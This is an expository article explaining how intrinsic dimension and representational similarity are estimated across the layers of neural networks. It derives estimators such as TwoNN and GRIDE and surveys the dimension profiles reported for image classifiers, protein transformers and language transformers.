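# Intrinsic dimension and representational similarity across the layers of neural networks

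## Layers, representations and what is measured across depth

Researchers use intrinsic dimension and representational similarity to measure what happens inside a neural network. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a sequence of steps called layers, each of which represents the input as a new list of numbers. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe a collection of these lists. Representational similarity measures how alike two layers arrange the same inputs. When researchers plot either measurement against depth, meaning position in the sequence of layers, they find similar shapes in many different networks, but they disagree about what those shapes mean.

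### How a layer produces a vector

In the simplest kind of layer, each output number is computed by taking a weighted sum of the input numbers and applying a fixed nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative results with zero. For example, suppose a layer with two outputs receives the input (2, 1). If the first output has weights 1 and −3, its sum is 2 − 3 = −1, which becomes 0. If the second has weights 2 and 1, its sum is 4 + 1 = 5, which stays 5. The layer therefore turns (2, 1) into (0, 5), which is the input to the next layer. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments that bring the network's final output closer to the desired one.

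After each layer, a neural network holds a vector, or ordered list of numbers, for a given input. This vector is the input's representation at that layer, also called its hidden state. The number of entries in the vector is its ambient dimension, which the network's designer fixes in advance. In convolutional networks, which process a picture by sliding small filters across it, the ambient dimension changes from layer to layer and typically ranges from about ten thousand to a million, as Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues note in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023). In a transformer, the design behind current language models and many models of proteins and images, it usually stays the same across layers. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) worked with five language models,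 each with 32 layers and an ambient dimension of 4,096.

A transformer takes its input as a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. In the protein models of Valeriani and colleagues, a token is one of about twenty amino acids, and in their image models it is one of 512 colours. The network assigns each token a starting vector, called its embedding, and each token then has its own vector at every layer. A sentence of 20 tokens in a model with an ambient dimension of 4,096 is represented at each layer by 20 vectors, or 81,920 numbers. Because many text tokens are only pieces of words, an embedding often represents less than a word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) studies how the early layers combine these pieces into word-level representations.

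### The residual stream

Each transformer layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a weighted mixture of what the vectors of other tokens contain. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token's vector separately, with arithmetic of the kind shown above. What sets the design apart from the simple layer is the last step. The result does not replace the vector that came in. The layer adds it on. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) gives the standard form as

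xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Fₗ(xₗ),

where xₗ is the hidden state at layer l and Fₗ is everything that the layer computes. (Through attention, Fₗ also depends on the vectors of other tokens, which the formula leaves out.) Applying the formula repeatedly from the embedding x₀ gives

x_L = x₀ + F₀(x₀) + F₁(x₁) + … + F_L₋₁(x_L₋₁).

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They point out that whatever a layer adds to it persists until a later layer cancels it.

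Neighbouring layers of a transformer resemble each other partly because each layer adds its update to the vector it receives. Suppose a token's vector has length 10 and the next layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to it. The cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors is 10/√101, or about 0.995, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. They would be this close to parallel whether the update carried something trivial or the whole answer to a question. The same applies to residual networks for images (ResNets), which add the output of a small group of layers to the group's input.

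Not all models now carry a single running vector for each token. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a recent model, describes an architecture with four parallel residual streams and learned rules for mixing them. Most interpretability methods assume one stream, as *Ablate and Rescue* observes, and do not transfer directly. With four streams, "the representation of this token at layer 12" is ambiguous until researchers choose one stream or a way to combine them.

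Researchers sample even a single stream at different places, so two plots "across depth" may not have the same thing on the horizontal axis. Cheng and colleagues take the vector after a full layer, with both the attention and MLP updates included. Valeriani and colleagues take it inside each layer, just after the first normalization step rescales it. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) studies ResNets and includes every intermediate result, so its depth axis has many more entries than the official number of layers.

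### One layer, many point clouds

A vector of two numbers is a point in the plane, and a vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 axes. In both spaces, the distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. A single point has no shape, so every measurement discussed here needs many points from the same layer. The set of representations used in a measurement is called the point cloud.

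Choosing the point cloud is easy for an image classifier because each image gives one vector per layer, so a thousand images give a thousand points. The choice is harder for a language model because each text gives one vector per token at each layer. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) treat the choice among these vectors as the first thing to settle. For example, 10,000 texts of 20 tokens each give 200,000 vectors at any one layer, and there are at least three reasonable ways to form a point cloud from them.

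One option is to keep only the vector of the last token in each text, as Cheng and colleagues do, which leaves 10,000 points in their samples. They choose the last token because attention in these models lets a token's vector draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last vector can contain information about the whole text. The model also uses this vector to predict what comes next. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) also uses last-token vectors, for prompts that pose a question, where the model predicts the answer from the last token. However, Cheng and colleagues cut their texts at a fixed length without regard to where sentences end, so the last token may be a full stop in one text and an article in the middle of a phrase in another.

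Another option is to average the vectors of all the tokens in a text, which also gives one point per text. Valeriani and colleagues do this because protein sequences vary in length, and distances are only defined between vectors with the same number of coordinates. However, averaging discards the arrangement within the sequence. For example, a two-token sequence with vectors (1, 0) and (3, 2) has the same average, (2, 1), as a sequence in which both vectors are (2, 1).

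The remaining option is to treat each token in a single text as a point. Twenty points would be too few for a reliable estimate, so Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, use 2,244 long texts, each cut to its first 1,024 tokens. Each text gives one cloud of points at each layer. They measure each cloud separately and average the results.

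In a last-token cloud, neighbouring points are texts that the model represents similarly, and the cloud's shape depends on how varied the texts are. In a single-text cloud, the points are positions in one passage, and the shape depends on how the tokens of that passage relate to each other. Viswanathan and colleagues draw this distinction when they compare their work with earlier last-token studies. A figure for "the intrinsic dimension of layer 15" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the cloud contains, and two studies can report opposite effects for the same model and both be correct.

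### Principal components

The oldest way to describe the shape of a cloud of points is to find the directions in which it is most stretched. The first principal component is the direction with the greatest variance, which is the points' average squared distance from their mean along that direction. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones, until no directions are left.

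*Introduction to Principal Components Analysis* gives an example with two variables, each scaled to a variance of 1, so the total variance is 2. The variables are positively correlated, and a plot of one against the other is an elongated cloud. The variance is 1.764 along the cloud's long axis and 0.236 across it, so the first principal component explains 1.764/2, or 88.2%, of the total and the second explains the other 11.8%. When both variables have a variance of 1, the components have variances 1 + r and 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the variables, here 0.764. If the variables were uncorrelated, each component would explain half of the total, the same share as each original variable.

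A set of hidden states with 4,096 coordinates each can have up to 4,096 principal components, which may explain very unequal shares of the variance. A component that explains a large share of a layer's variance is called a dominant direction.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally, which can differ from the number of large components. Points spaced evenly around a circle have variance split equally between two components, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because the angle alone is enough to locate a point on the circle. In the elongated cloud from the worked example, one component explains 88.2% of the variance, but the intrinsic dimension is 2 because the points within any small patch still spread in two directions. A dominant direction can therefore appear or vanish from one layer to the next while the intrinsic dimension stays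 the same.

### Two observations and the question they raise

A profile across depth plots a quantity layer by layer from input to output. The profile of intrinsic dimension, estimated from the distances between neighbouring points, tends to rise in the early layers and fall later. Schulte and Rügamer report that almost all the studies they reviewed, of image and text models alike, describe this pattern.

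The other observation comes from comparing layers with each other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) gives any two layers a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly they arrange the same inputs. A model with 32 layers plus the embedding has 33 sets of representations, and scoring every pair fills a square grid of 1,089 cells, the similarity map. Each layer matches itself perfectly, so the diagonal is all ones. One would expect the scores to fade gradually away from the diagonal. On the maps of some networks they do not, and a large square of uniformly high scores covers a long run of layers. Nguyen and colleagues named this pattern the block structure, and a block is one such run. (In writing on ResNets, "block" also means a small group of layers with one residual addition, and "stage" means the layers that share one image resolution. Neither usage has anything to do with blocks on a similarity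 map or with stages of processing.)

A hump in a profile seems to separate an early part of the network from a late part, and a block has visible edges. Both patterns therefore suggest processing stages, which are runs of layers that perform a different function from the layers before and after them. Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak in their profiles as a phase in which language models first form an abstract representation of the text. Valeriani and colleagues interpret their profiles as an expansion of the data, then a compression into meaningful categories, then a decoding back into detail.

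Experiments that alter a model's layers give independent support for the idea of stages. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers from language models and swapped neighbouring ones. From the effects and further experiments, they proposed four stages: the network joins tokens into words and names, builds up features of the context, converts these into candidate predictions, and then sharpens the prediction. They add that the boundaries are fuzzy and that stages can overlap. A course page by Kowshik and Loftus (2024), *Transformer Stages*, presents these stages and the intrinsic dimension peak reported by Cheng and colleagues as two views of one progression. But Lad and colleagues did not derive their stages from intrinsic dimension, and whether the two sets of boundaries fall at the same layers still needs to be checked.

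The patterns might also have causes that have little to do with function. Residual addition makes neighbouring layers somewhat similar, whatever they compute. The size of the network could matter too, especially relative to the amount of training data. Nguyen and colleagues tested this possibility by shrinking the training set while keeping the network the same. The measurement method could also contribute. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) distinguishes an estimator's behaviour from the dimension of the representation, since an estimate can rise when the dimension has not. Schulte and Rügamer go further and ask whether the familiar hump is related to intrinsic dimension at all.

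The question is whether humps and blocks reflect stages of processing or result from architecture, model size and the measurement method. The answer may differ for humps and blocks, and both explanations can sometimes hold. For example, an estimator could give the wrong dimension but still respond to a real change in the representations, and that change could coincide with a change in what the layers do.

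## Intrinsic dimension and how it is estimated

A sheet of paper rolled into a loose spiral is a shape that statisticians call the Swiss roll and use as a standard test. The roll takes up three dimensions, but any point on it can be located with two numbers, the distance along the sheet and the distance across it. Its intrinsic dimension (ID) is therefore 2. Any small enough patch of the roll is almost flat, like a patch of a plane. A shape whose small patches all resemble flat d-dimensional space is called a manifold of dimension d. Researchers who estimate the ID of hidden states usually assume that the states lie on or near a manifold whose dimension is far below the ambient dimension.

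### Counting points in a shrinking ball

The exact definition comes from counting. Suppose points cover the rolled sheet evenly, and take a small ball centred on one of them. The ball cuts a disc out of the sheet, so doubling its radius gives four times as many points. On a curve, doubling the radius gives twice as many points, and in a solid lump it gives eight times as many. In general the share of points inside a ball of radius r grows like rᵈ, where d is the dimension. Schulte and Rügamer use the formal version of this idea, the pointwise dimension at a point x:

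d(x) = lim (r → 0) log P(B(x, r)) / log r

Here B(x, r) is the ball of radius r around x, and P(B(x, r)) is the probability that a random data point falls inside it. If that probability is c·r², where c depends on how densely the points are packed, the quotient equals 2 + log c / log r. As r shrinks to 0, log r goes to minus infinity, so the second term vanishes and the limit is 2 for any c.

No finite sample reaches this limit, because a small enough ball around any one of, say, 10,000 distinct hidden states contains no others. Estimators therefore use the smallest distances available in the sample and assume that the points are spread evenly over those distances.

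### TwoNN

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, an estimator that needs only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour (r₁) and second-nearest neighbour (r₂). It is based on the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, which is always at least 1.

Assume that the density of points is constant out to the second neighbour, and let ω be the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The ball that just reaches the nearest neighbour has volume v₁ = ω r₁ᵈ. The shell between the two neighbours has volume v₂ = ω(r₂ᵈ − r₁ᵈ). Now imagine inflating a ball around the point. At constant density, the volume added before the surface meets the next data point follows an exponential distribution, the same law that describes waiting times between phone calls arriving at random. So v₁ and v₂ are independent draws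 from a single exponential distribution, whose mean depends on the density. The density cancels in their ratio, which leaves

P(v₂/v₁ > t) = 1/(1 + t).

From the two volume formulas, v₂/v₁ = μᵈ − 1. The ratio μ therefore exceeds a value m exactly when v₂/v₁ exceeds mᵈ − 1, and substituting this for t gives

P(μ > m) = m⁻ᵈ, for m ≥ 1.

This is a Pareto law with exponent d. Taking logarithms turns it into P(log μ > s) = e⁻ᵈˢ, an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. To estimate the dimension, one computes log μ at each of n points, averages, and takes the reciprocal:

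estimated ID = n / Σ log μᵢ

A mean log μ of 0.5 gives an estimated ID of 2, and a mean of 0.05 gives 20. Facco and colleagues instead fit the same law by sorting the ratios and plotting −log(1 − F) against log μ, where F is the fraction of ratios up to μ. They then fit a straight line through the origin, whose slope is d. They also discard the largest 10% of the ratios. On 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, the slope was 2.01 with or without this trimming, and on a 14-dimensional cube it was about 14 either way. For a 20-dimensional cloud with a few extremely distant points, trimming changed the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16.

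High dimensions are hard to measure because the ratios cluster just above 1. Setting m⁻ᵈ to one half gives a median ratio of 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for d = 2 and 1.26 for d = 3, but 1.035 for d = 20 and 1.034 for d = 21. Uneven density is a bigger problem than random scatter. Formulas in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) give a standard error of about d/√n, or 0.2 for a 20-dimensional cloud of 10,000 points, but this assumes constant density, which real data only approximate. If uneven density raises the mean of log μ by 0.005, a true dimension of 2 is estimated as 1.98, and a true dimension of 20 as 18.2.

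### Using more distant neighbours

An older estimator makes use of more of the neighbourhood. Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (2004), take the distances T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ from a point x to its k nearest neighbours and compute

estimated ID at x = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ log(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹,

where the sum runs over j from 1 to k − 1. Under constant density the k − 1 logarithms behave like independent draws from the exponential distribution with mean 1/d, so the formula is again the reciprocal of an average. It is the maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE), the value of d under which the observed distances are most probable. The variance at a single point is roughly d²/(k − 3), so more neighbours give a steadier estimate, but the density then has to be constant out to the kth neighbour. Levina and Bickel averaged the results over all points and over every k from 10 to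 20.

David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani later pointed out that one should average the reciprocals of the pointwise estimates and then invert the result. For two points with estimates of 10 and 30, this gives 15, whereas averaging the estimates directly gives 20. With this correction and k = 2, the MLE reduces to the TwoNN formula above.

A drawback of the MLE is that it uses every distance up to the kth. Neighbouring points share many of their neighbours, so their distances are not independent, as the derivation requires. The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator (GRIDE), which Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, proposed as an extension of TwoNN, keeps to two distances per point but takes them further out. In the usual setting the ratio is μ = r₂ₖ/rₖ, the distance to neighbour 2k divided by the distance to neighbour k.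 Under constant density its probability density is

f(μ) = d (μᵈ − 1)^(k−1) / [ B(k, k) · μ^((2k−1)d + 1) ],

where B is the beta function, which supplies a constant that does not depend on d. With k = 1 the formula becomes d·μ^(−d−1), the TwoNN law. Multiplying the densities of all n points and taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood

log L(d) = n log d + (k − 1) Σ log(μᵢᵈ − 1) − ((2k − 1)d + 1) Σ log μᵢ + constant.

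No formula gives the d that maximizes this expression, but the curve has a single peak, so a computer finds it easily.

The median ratio is 2^(1/d) for every k, because the ball out to neighbour 2k typically has twice the volume of the ball out to neighbour k. As k grows, the ratios cluster more tightly around this median. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) shows this in its plots of the GRIDE likelihoods for dimensions 1, 2, 5 and 10, which overlap less as k increases from 1 to 256.

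The number k sets the neighbourhood scale, but its definition varies between papers. Cheng and colleagues use k for the nearer of the two neighbours being compared, while Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, use it for the farther one. Setting k = 128 therefore means comparing the 128th and 256th nearest neighbours in the first notation, and the 64th and 128th in the second. Osman and colleagues run GRIDE at six scales, from k = 16 to k = 512, on clouds of 10,000 last-token vectors.

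### Noise, curvature and the search for a plateau

A rolled sheet of real paper has some thickness, so points closer together than that thickness can differ in three directions, and at that scale the sheet is three-dimensional. Noise in data has a similar effect, so the intrinsic dimension under the exact definition can differ from the number researchers want. Facco and colleagues give the example of a molecule with N atoms. Without rigid bonds, its configurations have dimension 3N, and an ideal estimator with unlimited data would return 3N. But most of those directions allow only tiny movements, and the useful number is the much smaller count of directions in which the molecule moves freely.

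They demonstrated the effect with 50,000 points on a plane, to which they added a little random noise in 20 further directions. TwoNN has no k to vary, so they changed its scale by thinning the data, which makes neighbours more distant. With samples of around 1,000 points, the estimate levelled off at 2. With larger samples it rose, because the nearest neighbours were close enough for the noise to matter. More data can therefore give a higher estimated ID even when the source of the data has not changed. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe TwoNN as invariant to sample size, but this experiment supports that only over the range of sample sizes where the estimate stayed near 2.

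GRIDE allows the same scan without discarding points. Denti and colleagues tested it on 5,000 points along a spiral in three dimensions, with noise added to all three coordinates. The spiral's true ID is 1 because a single number determines a position on it.

| Estimator | Neighbours compared | Points used | Estimated ID | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 1 and 2 | 5,000 | 2.99 | 2.91 to 3.08 |
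| TwoNN, thinned | 1 and 2 | 50 | 3.54 | 2.68 to 4.68 |
| TwoNN, thinned further | 1 and 2 | 5 | 1.71 | 0.69 to 4.37 |
| GRIDE | 2 and 4 | 5,000 | 3.01 | 2.95 to 3.07 |
| GRIDE | 100 and 200 | 5,000 | 2.70 | 2.69 to 2.71 |
| GRIDE | 250 and 500 | 5,000 | 1.56 | 1.56 to 1.56 |
| GRIDE | 750 and 1,500 | 5,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 |

Several of the intervals are very narrow but far from 1. Such a confidence interval covers only the scatter expected if the assumptions hold, and does not show whether they do. The usual remedy is to estimate the ID at many scales and look for a plateau, a range of k over which the estimate stays roughly constant. This could be misleading on the spiral, because the estimates at the two smallest scales are both about 3, the dimension of the noise. In a second test with weaker noise, the GRIDE estimate did settle near 1.

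Large neighbourhoods also cause errors. On the Swiss roll, a ball wide enough to reach the next turn of the spiral includes points that are far away along the sheet, so the count grows faster than r² and the estimate rises. Uneven density and the edges of the cloud also matter more as the neighbourhood widens. Denti and colleagues sampled 10,000 noise-free points from cubes of 2 to 10 dimensions and found that the estimates fell as k grew, approaching 1 when the farther neighbour was almost the farthest point in the sample.

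A falling estimate could therefore mean that the scale has grown past the noise, or that the neighbourhood has become too large for the constant-density assumption to hold. The noisy spiral does not show which explanation applies, because its true dimension is 1 and oversized neighbourhoods also pull the estimate towards 1.

Researchers studying language models choose the scale partly by judgement. Cheng and colleagues estimate the ID at a range of scales for each combination of model, corpus and layer, and pick a k on a plateau by eye. Schulte and Rügamer average over six scales, from neighbours 1 and 2 up to neighbours 32 and 64. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) presents a method that automatically chooses a separate neighbourhood size for each point. That choice still requires balancing robustness to noise against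 keeping the density constant within each neighbourhood.

### Underestimation in high dimensions

Even without noise, estimates are too low when the true dimension is high. If 10,000 points are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, a ball needs a volume of 1/10,000 to contain one neighbour on average. In two dimensions its radius is about 0.006, which is tiny compared with the square. In 20 dimensions a ball of radius 1 has a volume of only 0.026, so the required radius is about 0.76. Such a ball sticks out of the cube in most directions, so the nearest neighbour is even further away than this, and the neighbourhood is not local. The number of points has to grow exponentially with the dimension to keep neighbours equally close.

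At such distances, a growing ball starts to extend beyond the data. The number of points inside it then rises more slowly than rᵈ, so an estimator that assumes growth like rᵈ returns a smaller d. Edges explain only part of this underestimate. Levina and Bickel found that removing points near the edge improved the estimates little. They also tested points on the surface of a sphere, which has no edge, and all three estimators they compared still gave values that were too low in higher dimensions. They attributed most of the error to sparse samples. Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data*, conclude more broadly that no existing estimator was reliable when neighbourhoods contained too few points. They propose one based on the flat approximation to the manifold around each point.

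Some estimators try to correct the bias by simulation. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) describes one that draws random samples from a ball of each candidate dimension, with as many points as the data, and chooses the dimension whose neighbour distances best match those in the data. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* uses the GRIDE ratio in a scheme of this type. In 2004, Levina and Bickel had objected to calibration because each sample size needs its own correction and because the bias depends on how the points are distributed. Simulating with the right number of points addresses the first objection but not the second, because hidden states are not evenly distributed over a ball.

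Levina and Bickel were reassured by the expectation that most interesting data would have a low ID anyway. This is harder to accept for neural networks. Cheng and colleagues report estimates in the tens for hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, but an estimator with a strong downward bias would return low values even if the true dimension were high. Schulte and Rügamer extended the usual tests to much higher true dimensions and found that the underestimation grew drastically.

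Researchers often respond by treating the estimate as a lower bound. This works only if sparse sampling is the main source of error. Noise can push the estimate above the number of directions in which the data vary appreciably, as on the spiral. If that number is the quantity of interest, the estimate is then not a bound in either direction. Comparing layers also requires more than a lower bound at each one, because it assumes that the bias is similar across layers. Schulte and Rügamer reject this assumption too, citing a proof that the true dimension cannot rise with depth.

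### Measures based on principal components

Several other quantities are also called dimensionality, and most of them come from principal components. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, distinguish the ID from the embedding dimension, which is the number of linear dimensions that a point cloud spans. A flat circle has an ID of 1 and an embedding dimension of 2, and twisting it can raise the embedding dimension without changing the ID. Recordings from neurons that track the direction of a mouse's head form a ring so twisted that its embedding dimension is much larger than its ID of 1.

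Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the principal components, and let pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλⱼ be the share of the total variance that component i explains. Three measures are common.

- The number of components needed for a set share of the variance is the smallest m for which p₁ + … + pₘ reaches a threshold, commonly 80%.
- The participation ratio is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which equals 1/Σpᵢ².
- Spectral entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and e^H converts it into an effective number of components.

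If D components have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio and e^H both equal D. Adding another component with very little variance barely changes either. ID estimators behave quite differently, as three artificial clouds show. The first is a flat circle. The second is a ring in ten dimensions with coordinates cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on up to sin 5θ. The third consists of five normally distributed variables, each pair with a correlation of 0.5.

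| Cloud | Components for 80% | Participation ratio | e^H | True ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat circle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Twisted ring | 8 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Five correlated variables | 3 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 5 |

The linear measures are far too high for the twisted ring and too low for the correlated variables. In the correlated cloud, one component explains 60% of the variance and the other four explain 10% each. Levina and Bickel ran their estimator on clouds of this type with varying correlation, and the estimate stayed near 5 until the correlation was very close to 1. At that extreme the estimate depended on the sample size, because the cloud looked like a line with 100 points but filled out the space around it with 2,000.

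A stronger dominant direction can widen the gap between the linear measures and the ID much further. Suppose one component of a 4,096-dimensional cloud explains 90% of the variance and the others share the rest equally. The participation ratio is then about 1.2, close to the value for a straight line, and e^H is about 3.2, but the ID could still be in the thousands.

Linear measures have a sampling bias as well. For the participation ratio, Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for data with P inputs and Q recorded coordinates:

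average of 1/(measured ratio) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/(true ratio)

The rule assumes that there are many inputs and many coordinates, that the inputs are roughly equal in size to one another, and that the coordinates are too. The 1/Q term matters mainly in neuroscience, where an experiment records a small sample of the neurons. In a language model all the coordinates are available, so the main concern is the number of inputs. If the true ratio is 100, the measured ratio is about 67 with 200 inputs and about 99 with 10,000.

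Chun and colleagues trace the bias to repeated indices. The participation ratio depends on averages of products of activations from pairs of inputs, and in a finite sample some products pair an input with itself. Chun and colleagues remove almost all of the bias by averaging only over products whose indices all differ. The ID estimators have no comparably simple correction, because their bias depends on the unknown shape of the cloud.

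### The intrinsic dimension of parameter space

A separate line of research uses the term "intrinsic dimension" for a property of training. Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how many adjustable numbers a network needs to learn a task. They fixed the starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix M, then trained only a short vector z, which determines the full set of weights by θ = θ₀ + Mz. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of z with which training reaches a chosen level of performance, typically 90% of what training all the weights achieves. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the idea to adapting pretrained language models to new tasks. According to Cheng and colleagues, a low intrinsic dimension goes with easier adaptation, and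 this finding helped motivate low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a widely used method that adapts a model through small additions to its weights.

This quantity depends on both the network and the task. It is one number for the whole network, so it has no profile across depth, and computing it doesn't require a point cloud or distances between hidden states. A model that needs only a few hundred adjustable numbers to learn a task could still have hidden states of high or low ID at any layer.

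## Where intrinsic dimension rises and falls in trained networks

The hump in profiles of estimated ID varies in height and position between studies, and some networks have two humps. This variation comes partly from the networks and partly from the point clouds and estimators that researchers chose.

### Image classifiers

Two papers from 2019 described the pattern in networks that classify images. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) ran TwoNN on convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested AlexNet, VGG networks and ResNets, and each point cloud contained the representations of 3,500 training images at one layer. The estimated ID rose over the early layers, peaked, and then fell progressively towards the output, a shape they named the hunchback. They did not find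 it in untrained networks or in networks trained on randomized labels. Principal component analysis did not reveal the shape.

They also found that networks with a lower ID in the last hidden layer classified new images more accurately. Valeriani and colleagues report that the estimates for this layer ranged from 13 to 24. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) recounts a similar relation within a single network during training, where the ID of the final layer fell with each pass through the training data while test accuracy rose. When some of the labels were wrong, the ID fell and then rose as the network began to memorize the errors, while test accuracy rose and then fell.

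The relation does not extend to individual classes. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* tests this on ResNet-152 by estimating the ID separately for each of the 895 ImageNet classes that have 1,300 training images. The estimates averaged 19 and ranged from 13 to 29, but the network classified the low-ID classes hardly any better than the others. The link therefore holds across whole networks, which also differ in depth, width and design, and any of these differences could affect both the ID and the accuracy.

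The same work extends the ResNet-152 profile from 3,500 images to 90,000, measured at eight depths. The estimate peaked at layer 34 of 153 and fell to about 20 at the output. TwoNN and GRIDE gave similar values. Both estimates fell as the neighbourhood grew, and they fell most where they were highest, so a wider neighbourhood flattens the hump.

Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the ID of single-class point clouds rose in the early layers and fell in the final ones. They studied two networks, one that classified the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet that classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They estimated the ID of each class separately and averaged the results, so differences between classes did not affect the estimates. The pattern appeared with both a local estimator, which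 depends on the distances between nearest neighbours, and a global one, which depends on typical distances across the whole cloud, measured along a graph that links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours.

Recanatesi and colleagues traced the rises and falls in intrinsic dimension to particular operations. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, increased the estimated dimension by about 16% on average. Most of the decrease occurred just before ReLU, when the network applied a layer's weights.

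The fall in ID is harder to interpret in classifiers because their layers also get narrower. The layers of the Fashion-MNIST network shrink from 25,088 coordinates to 6,272, 1,568, 288, 64 and finally 10, and points in a ten-dimensional space cannot have an ID above 10. In ResNet-152, the output has an estimated ID of about 20, far below the limit of 1,000 set by its number of coordinates.

### Protein and image transformers

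A transformer usually keeps the same ambient dimension from layer to layer, so narrower layers cannot explain a fall in its intrinsic dimension (ID). Valeriani and colleagues used TwoNN to estimate ID in ESM-2, a family of protein models that learn by filling in hidden amino acids. Each point was the average vector of one of 25,299 protein sequences.

The estimated intrinsic dimension rises and falls over roughly the first third of the layers, peaking at about 20 in the model with 35 million parameters, 25 in the one with 650 million and 32 in the one with 3 billion. It then stays between 5 and 7 for more than half of the network. In the last layers it climbs back towards its value at the input. Valeriani and colleagues attribute this climb to the training task, which requires the model to recover missing amino acids.

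Larger models have a higher peak but nearly the same plateau, even though the ambient dimension grows from 480 in the smallest to 2,560 in the largest. Valeriani and colleagues compare the plateau with an earlier estimate of 6 to 12, which Elena Facco and others obtained from alignments of protein sequences without using a neural network. They take the agreement as a sign that the plateau reflects how much proteins vary through evolution, but the ranges overlap only between 6 and 7.

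The other family, Image GPT (iGPT), consists of transformers that treat a picture as a sequence of coloured pixels and predict each pixel from the ones before it. Here each point was the average vector of one of 90,000 ImageNet pictures. The ID peaked at about 25, 28 and 32 in models with 76 million, 455 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In the smallest model it rose and fell once, much as in a classifier. In the two larger models it fell from its peak to a minimum of about 22 about 40% of the way through, then rose to a second, lower peak near the end. At the output it was again close to its value at the input.

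The largest iGPT model and the largest ESM-2 model both peak at an intrinsic dimension of about 32, but the drop afterward is much smaller in iGPT. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* also covers the iGPT models, again with 90,000 ImageNet pictures, but uses GRIDE instead of TwoNN. In the largest model, it found a minimum of 24.2 after layer 23 of 48 and a second peak of 28 at layer 41. This minimum is about two units higher than with TwoNN and somewhat deeper in the network. Differences of one or two units between studies may be due more to the method than to the networks.

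### Language models

Cheng and colleagues measured the ID in five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. Their text came from novels (Bookcorpus), Wikipedia articles (Wikitext) and the Pile, a collection that includes web pages, code and books. From each source they took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens and divided the last-token vectors into five clouds of 10,000. They estimated the ID using GRIDE with k between 16 and 128.

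All five models had a hump in intrinsic dimension. In four of them it began at about layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it came later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. Cheng and colleagues set these boundaries by convention. The hump ends at the first inflection point after the maximum, where the downward slope stops getting steeper, and starts at the layer before the maximum where the estimate matches its value at the end of the hump.

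The hump began at nearly the same layer for all three sources of text, but it was lower for Bookcorpus. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this corpus, which consists of novels in lower-case letters, resembles the models' training data least. All five models also had a second peak towards the end, but it was as high as the first only in OLMo-7B.

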